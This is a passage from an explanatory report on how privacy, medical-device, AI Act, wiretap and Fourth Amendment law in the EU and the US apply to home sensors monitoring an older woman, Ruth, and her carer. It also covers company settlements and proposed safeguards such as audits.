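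Two later judgments of the same court strengthen the protection. In a 2023 case about Meta, the court held that the stricter rules apply whether or not the information is correct, and whether or not the company was looking for it. In 2024 it held that online orders for medicines sold only in pharmacies are health data, even though the customer may be buying for somebody else. A false message that Ruth "may have memory problems" should therefore get the same protection as a true one.

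But almost any signal from a home can reveal something about health, and the rulings don't define how remote an inference must be before the ordinary rules apply again. The law may also change. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported on 1 July that a proposal to amend the GDPR was still going through the EU's legislative process, and that disagreement had delayed a vote planned for 29 June.

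American health-privacy law depends mainly on who holds the data. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) applies to health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and firms that handle data for them. HIPAA would protect the readings from Ruth's bed mat if her hospital supplied it and hired a company to run it, but not if Clare bought the same mat online. A separate federal rule requires the makers of some health apps and devices to notify users after a breach, which includes sharing their data without permission.

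Washington State passed the My Health My Data Act in 2023, and most of it has been in force since March 2024. The Act's definition of health data expressly includes conclusions that a company derives from other information, including by machine learning. A company needs consent to collect such data unless they are necessary for something the consumer requested, and accepting general terms of use does not count as consent. Selling the data requires a signed authorisation, and individuals can sue.

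If Ruth lived in Seattle, a company would normally have to ask for her consent before using her old sleep records to predict dementia. But the company could argue that "health insights" were always part of the service. The more broadly a company describes its product, the more uses of data it can present as necessary. This is the Act's main weakness for devices that do many things.

### When does a monitor become a medical device?

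In both the United States and the EU, the same sensor can be a wellness gadget or a medical device, depending largely on what its maker intends it for.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued its current policy, *General Wellness* (2026), on 6 January 2026. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) explains that software meant only to encourage a healthy lifestyle, and unrelated to any disease, falls outside the legal definition of a medical device. For hardware with the same purpose, the FDA only chooses not to enforce the rules, and it could reverse that choice without a new law.

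Northeastern University's *New Published FDA Guidance* (2026) lists examples of acceptable wellness claims, such as helping people relax or improving the flow of "qi". The second shows that the category has little to do with whether a product works.

The new policy loosens the rules for wearables. According to Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026), it covers non-invasive products that estimate blood pressure, blood glucose or oxygen saturation, provided that the results are for wellness only and the product does not endanger anyone or replace an FDA-authorised device. Six months earlier, the FDA had sent a warning letter to Whoop, a wristband maker, for offering blood-pressure estimates without authorisation.

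Suppose the software detects that Ruth's nights have changed. "Ruth slept five hours" is a wellness message, but software designed to send the message "Ruth may have a urinary infection" is a medical device because the message names a disease. A company could avoid the stricter rules for medical devices by writing "Ruth's nights look different lately" instead. The software would do the same analysis and Clare would still worry, but nobody would have checked how often the warning was wrong.

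Requiring authorisation for every sleep score would keep cheap and mostly harmless products off the market. But a company that wants its product to warn of a disease can apply for authorisation. In September 2025 the FDA cleared a passive screening feature for the Apple Watch that analyses 30 days of pulse readings for signs of high blood pressure. In Apple's validation study, the feature flagged about 41% of people with high blood pressure and wrongly flagged about 8% of those without it. A cleared feature can therefore miss most cases, but a buyer can at least look up how many it misses.

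The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 lists prediction and prognosis among the purposes that make software a medical device. Software sold to predict dementia would qualify, even if it never made a diagnosis. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs approval from an independent body. The regulation excludes software for lifestyle and well-being, which gives European companies an incentive to describe their products vaguely.

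### What does the EU AI Act say about emotion recognition?

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans AI that infers people's emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban does not cover homes as such. Elsewhere the Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk, so makers must manage its risks, test it and document how it works. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply to emotion recognition from August 2026.

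| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people that emotion recognition is in use | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk rules for emotion recognition outside the ban | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A system put on the market before the high-risk rules apply to it is exempt from them unless its maker significantly changes the design. Companies therefore have a reason to release emotion-sensing speakers before December 2027.

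The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* define emotions broadly but exclude physical states such as pain and tiredness. A system counts as emotion recognition only if it infers emotions from biometric data, such as a person's voice, face, heartbeat or way of walking. A smart speaker that infers sadness from someone's tone therefore counts, but one that infers it from a transcript of their words does not, although the person might mind both equally. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* adds that the guidelines do not distinguish mood from emotion, which leaves it unclear whether the ban covers software that detects mood.

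The ban exists partly because employers have power over workers, and schools over students. Relatives can have power too. *Social and Societal Issues in AAL* (Lutz, Miguel and colleagues, 2025), a review of technology for assisted living, describes a "stark power imbalance" between the people such systems monitor and the carers, relatives and friends around them. This imbalance is an argument for extending the ban to homes, but a total ban would also prevent a person who can no longer describe her distress from having a device that might detect it. Yi and colleagues found that most of the people they surveyed would try such a device.

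The duty to inform is a weak compromise. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, people must be told that the system is operating, but need not be told its purpose. The Act does not cover personal, non-professional use. A care agency would have to tell Ruth that it was analysing her emotions, but Clare would not have to if she had bought the device herself.

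### May a device record conversations?

Under US federal law, a person may generally record a conversation if she takes part in it or one participant agrees. About a dozen states, including California, Florida and Washington, require everyone's consent for at least some private conversations. In California, a person who is recorded illegally can sue for $5,000 per violation, or three times her actual losses if that is more.

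Under the federal rule, somebody who isn't in a conversation needs a participant's consent to listen to or record it. If Ruth's speaker captured her carer's phone call to a lawyer, neither the carer nor the lawyer would have consented. If Clare deliberately listened in from another town, she could be breaking federal law in any state.

It is less clear how these laws apply to a device that keeps only a summary, like Apple's Siri Recap. Federal law defines the "contents" of a conversation to include information about its substance or meaning, so a summary may still count as contents even if the audio is deleted. The outcome may also depend on whether a person talking in a café could reasonably expect privacy, and whether the wearer intended to capture her speech. The carer has a stronger case than the café's customers because she was making a private call in a house.

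Germany makes it a crime to record private speech without permission and bans microphones disguised as everyday objects. In 2017 its telecommunications regulator applied the ban to My Friend Cayla, an internet-connected doll, and told parents to destroy it. An owner's consent made no difference, because the doll could also record other people.

All these laws protect speech, so a motion sensor, a bed mat or a camera without sound can record a great deal about a person without breaking any of them.

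### Can the police obtain the data?

In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the US Supreme Court considered police use of a sensor to examine a home from outside. Federal agents in a car had pointed a thermal imager at Danny Kyllo's home in Oregon and detected unusual heat from part of the roof and a side wall. They inferred that he was growing cannabis under lamps, used the scan to get a warrant, and found more than 100 plants.

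The court decided five to four that the scan was itself a search, and so presumptively needed a warrant. The government argued that the imager registered only heat leaving the house, and the dissenting judges argued that the agents had merely drawn inferences from that heat. The majority rejected both arguments. It noted that such a device might show when "the lady of the house" takes her nightly bath. A sensor outside Ruth's bathroom reveals much the same information.

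The rule covers technology that is "not in general public use". Thermal imagers were rare in 2001, but millions of homes now have routers that can sense movement. As this kind of sensing becomes common, the police may argue that they no longer need a warrant to use it from the street. It would be perverse for people to lose protection because companies had sold so many sensors.

*Kyllo* also concerned data that the government had collected itself. Data held by companies traditionally get less protection, because the Supreme Court ruled in the 1970s that people give up their expectation of privacy in records they hand to a bank or telephone company. The Court limited this principle in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which requires a warrant for long-term records of a mobile phone's location. The ruling did not decide whether police need a warrant for a motion sensor's log.

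In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), a federal appeals court considered city electricity meters that recorded each household's use every 15 minutes. Somebody could infer from the readings when people were at home and what they were doing. Citing *Kyllo*, the court held that collecting the readings was a search. But it found the search reasonable because the city was running an electricity supply, not investigating crimes.

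Federal statutes add protection. Police generally need a warrant for stored recordings, but a court order or subpoena is enough for some other records. Companies may also hand over data voluntarily in an emergency. In July 2022 Amazon told a senator that Ring, its home camera company, had given footage to police without a warrant or the owner's consent 11 times that year. Comcast's terms for WiFi Motion also allow disclosure outside emergencies, subject to these laws.

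Home data can also mislead the police. In a 2015 murder case in Arkansas, they obtained recordings from James Bates's Echo with his consent. They also had data from his water meter, which showed heavy use in the early hours. Prosecutors took this as a sign that he had washed away evidence, while his lawyers said the meter's clock was wrong. Prosecutors dropped the charge in 2017, saying the evidence had more than one reasonable explanation.

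The easiest way for police to get Ruth's log may be to ask her daughter, Clare. Constitutional limits on searches bind only the government, so Clare can open the app and show an officer when her mother was up, and Ruth might never hear about it.

In the EU, police powers depend mostly on national law. But since 18 August 2026, authorities in one member state have been able to order a company in another to produce stored data, normally within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency.

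### What companies have paid

The best-known American cases about home devices ended in settlements. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, brought two of them in 2023. Customers brought the others as class actions.

| Case | Allegation | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| FTC and Justice Department against Amazon over Alexa, 2023 | It kept children's voice recordings indefinitely and did not fully carry out parents' requests to delete data | $25 million penalty |
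| FTC against Ring, 2023 | It gave staff needless access to private videos and failed to stop hackers | $5.8 million for refunds |
| Customers against Apple over Siri, settlement filed December 2024 | Siri recorded private conversations after activating by mistake | $95 million |
| Customers against Google over Google Assistant, settlement filed January 2026 | Google Assistant did the same | $68 million |

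According to the FTC's complaint against Ring, one employee watched thousands of videos of women over several months, from cameras in places such as bedrooms and bathrooms. Hackers also broke into the accounts of about 55,000 American customers, and some used the cameras to shout threats and insults at children and older people. In 2024 the FTC sent more than $5.6 million to about 117,000 customers, an average of about $48 each.

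These sums are small for the companies. Amazon's sales in 2023 were about $575 billion, so it took in the equivalent of the Alexa penalty about every 23 minutes. The orders that came with the FTC's settlements probably matter more, because losing a model can cost a company that depends on AI more than a fine. Amazon had to delete some children's data and stop using them to train its software, and Ring had to delete models it had built from videos its staff should not have reviewed.

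None of the four companies admitted breaking the law. The cases concerned children, broken promises, careless security and accidental recording. No case tested whether a company could legally sell accurate inferences that it had described in its terms of service.

### Would impact assessments, audits or ethics boards help?

Much of this law works only after somebody has complained, so researchers and regulators have proposed checks that come earlier.

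An impact assessment is a written study, completed before a system launches, of whom the system could harm and how to reduce that harm. The GDPR already requires one for high-risk processing. For a fall detector, it should cover the risks to the carer and the grandson as well as to Ruth. But the company usually writes the assessment itself and does not have to publish it, so it can list the risks and launch the product unchanged. Publishing the assessment would let outsiders compare what the company predicted with what happened.

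Outside auditors have less reason to be lenient. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) argues for audits by third parties who are independent of the company and have a legal right of access. An auditor could check whether Ruth's deleted records are really gone, or how often the software wrongly flags people who have had a stroke. She would have to see some very private data, and the company could change the software the week after she left. Recruiting volunteers to test the system in their own homes would reduce the privacy problem, and repeating the audit after major updates would help catch later changes, at some expense.

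In *Consumer Subject Review Boards* (2013), the legal scholar Ryan Calo suggested that companies set up boards to review how they study and use their customers, modelled on the committees that approve medical research. Care services could set up similar boards, including clients and care workers, to review sensors before they are installed in clients' homes. The board would be responsible for asking what happens when a client refuses. Small agencies might not be able to run one, though, and a board that depends on the agency may approve whatever the agency wants. It would also have little evidence on some harms. Lutz and colleagues point out that research on whether surveillance makes people inhibit themselves has concentrated on governments, so little is known about the effect of years of monitoring at home. A care service's board would also not review devices that people buy online themselves.

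A narrower rule can be easier to enforce. Since 2016, Illinois has let nursing-home residents put cameras in their rooms only if their roommates, if any, consent and a sign at the entrance warns visitors, and an inspector can check both conditions in a few minutes.

Rules on secondary use limit what anyone may do with data collected for another purpose. From 2029, the EU's regulation on the European Health Data Space, adopted in 2025, will let researchers apply for health data, including data from wellness apps, unless the person it concerns has opted out. It forbids them to use the data for advertising or to raise anyone's insurance premiums. These limits cover only data obtained through the new system. If the maker of Ruth's watch reused data it already holds, Ruth would have to rely on the GDPR.

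Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019) propose a stricter approach in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*. Before drawing a high-risk inference, a company would have to show why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why it is relevant to the company's purpose, and whether the method is reliable. People could then challenge the result. Companies would object to the cost and to disclosing trade secrets. Researchers would have a better objection, since they often can't know whether data support an inference, such as predicting dementia from old sleep records, until they have tried it. Exempting research that produces no result about an identifiable person would answer most of that objection.

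Of these proposals, a ban on particular secondary uses would help Ruth most, as long as it applied to the company that holds her data. An assessment or audit might lead the company not to sell her sleep log to an insurer, but a ban would make the sale illegal even if nobody had reviewed it.

### Which rule protects Ruth's carer?

The carer spends every weekday morning among the sensors, and the law protects her speech much better than her movements. If the speaker captured her call to her lawyer, she could rely on federal recording law and, in some states, a stricter state law. The hall sensor records no speech, but its log shows when she arrived, how long she spent in each room and when she left.

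American privacy law mostly does not cover such a log. HIPAA does not apply to a sensor that Clare bought. Even Washington's health data law excludes people acting in an employment context, so it could protect Ruth, but not the carer who lifts her, from an inference about back pain. Federal labour law excludes domestic workers employed by a household. A few states offer carers more protection. Massachusetts forbids household employers to monitor a domestic worker's private communications, though this again covers only what she says. Connecticut requires employers to give written notice of electronic monitoring on their premises, but Ruth's home is not the employer's premises if an agency employs the carer.

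The carer would be better protected in Europe, especially if an agency had installed the sensors. The agency would have to follow the GDPR in full and tell her what it recorded. It would probably also be barred from analysing her emotions, because the Commission's guidelines treat any setting where people work as a workplace, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the Dutch regulator includes home working. If Clare had installed the sensors, Clare could claim the household exception. The carer would have a good reply in *Ryneš*, since checking on a paid worker is hardly a "purely" personal activity, but she would have to argue this against the family that pays her.

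In Ruth's home, Clare could use the sensor's log to complain that the carer left at 11.40 instead of noon. In most states, the carer would struggle to find a law requiring anyone to tell her about the sensor.
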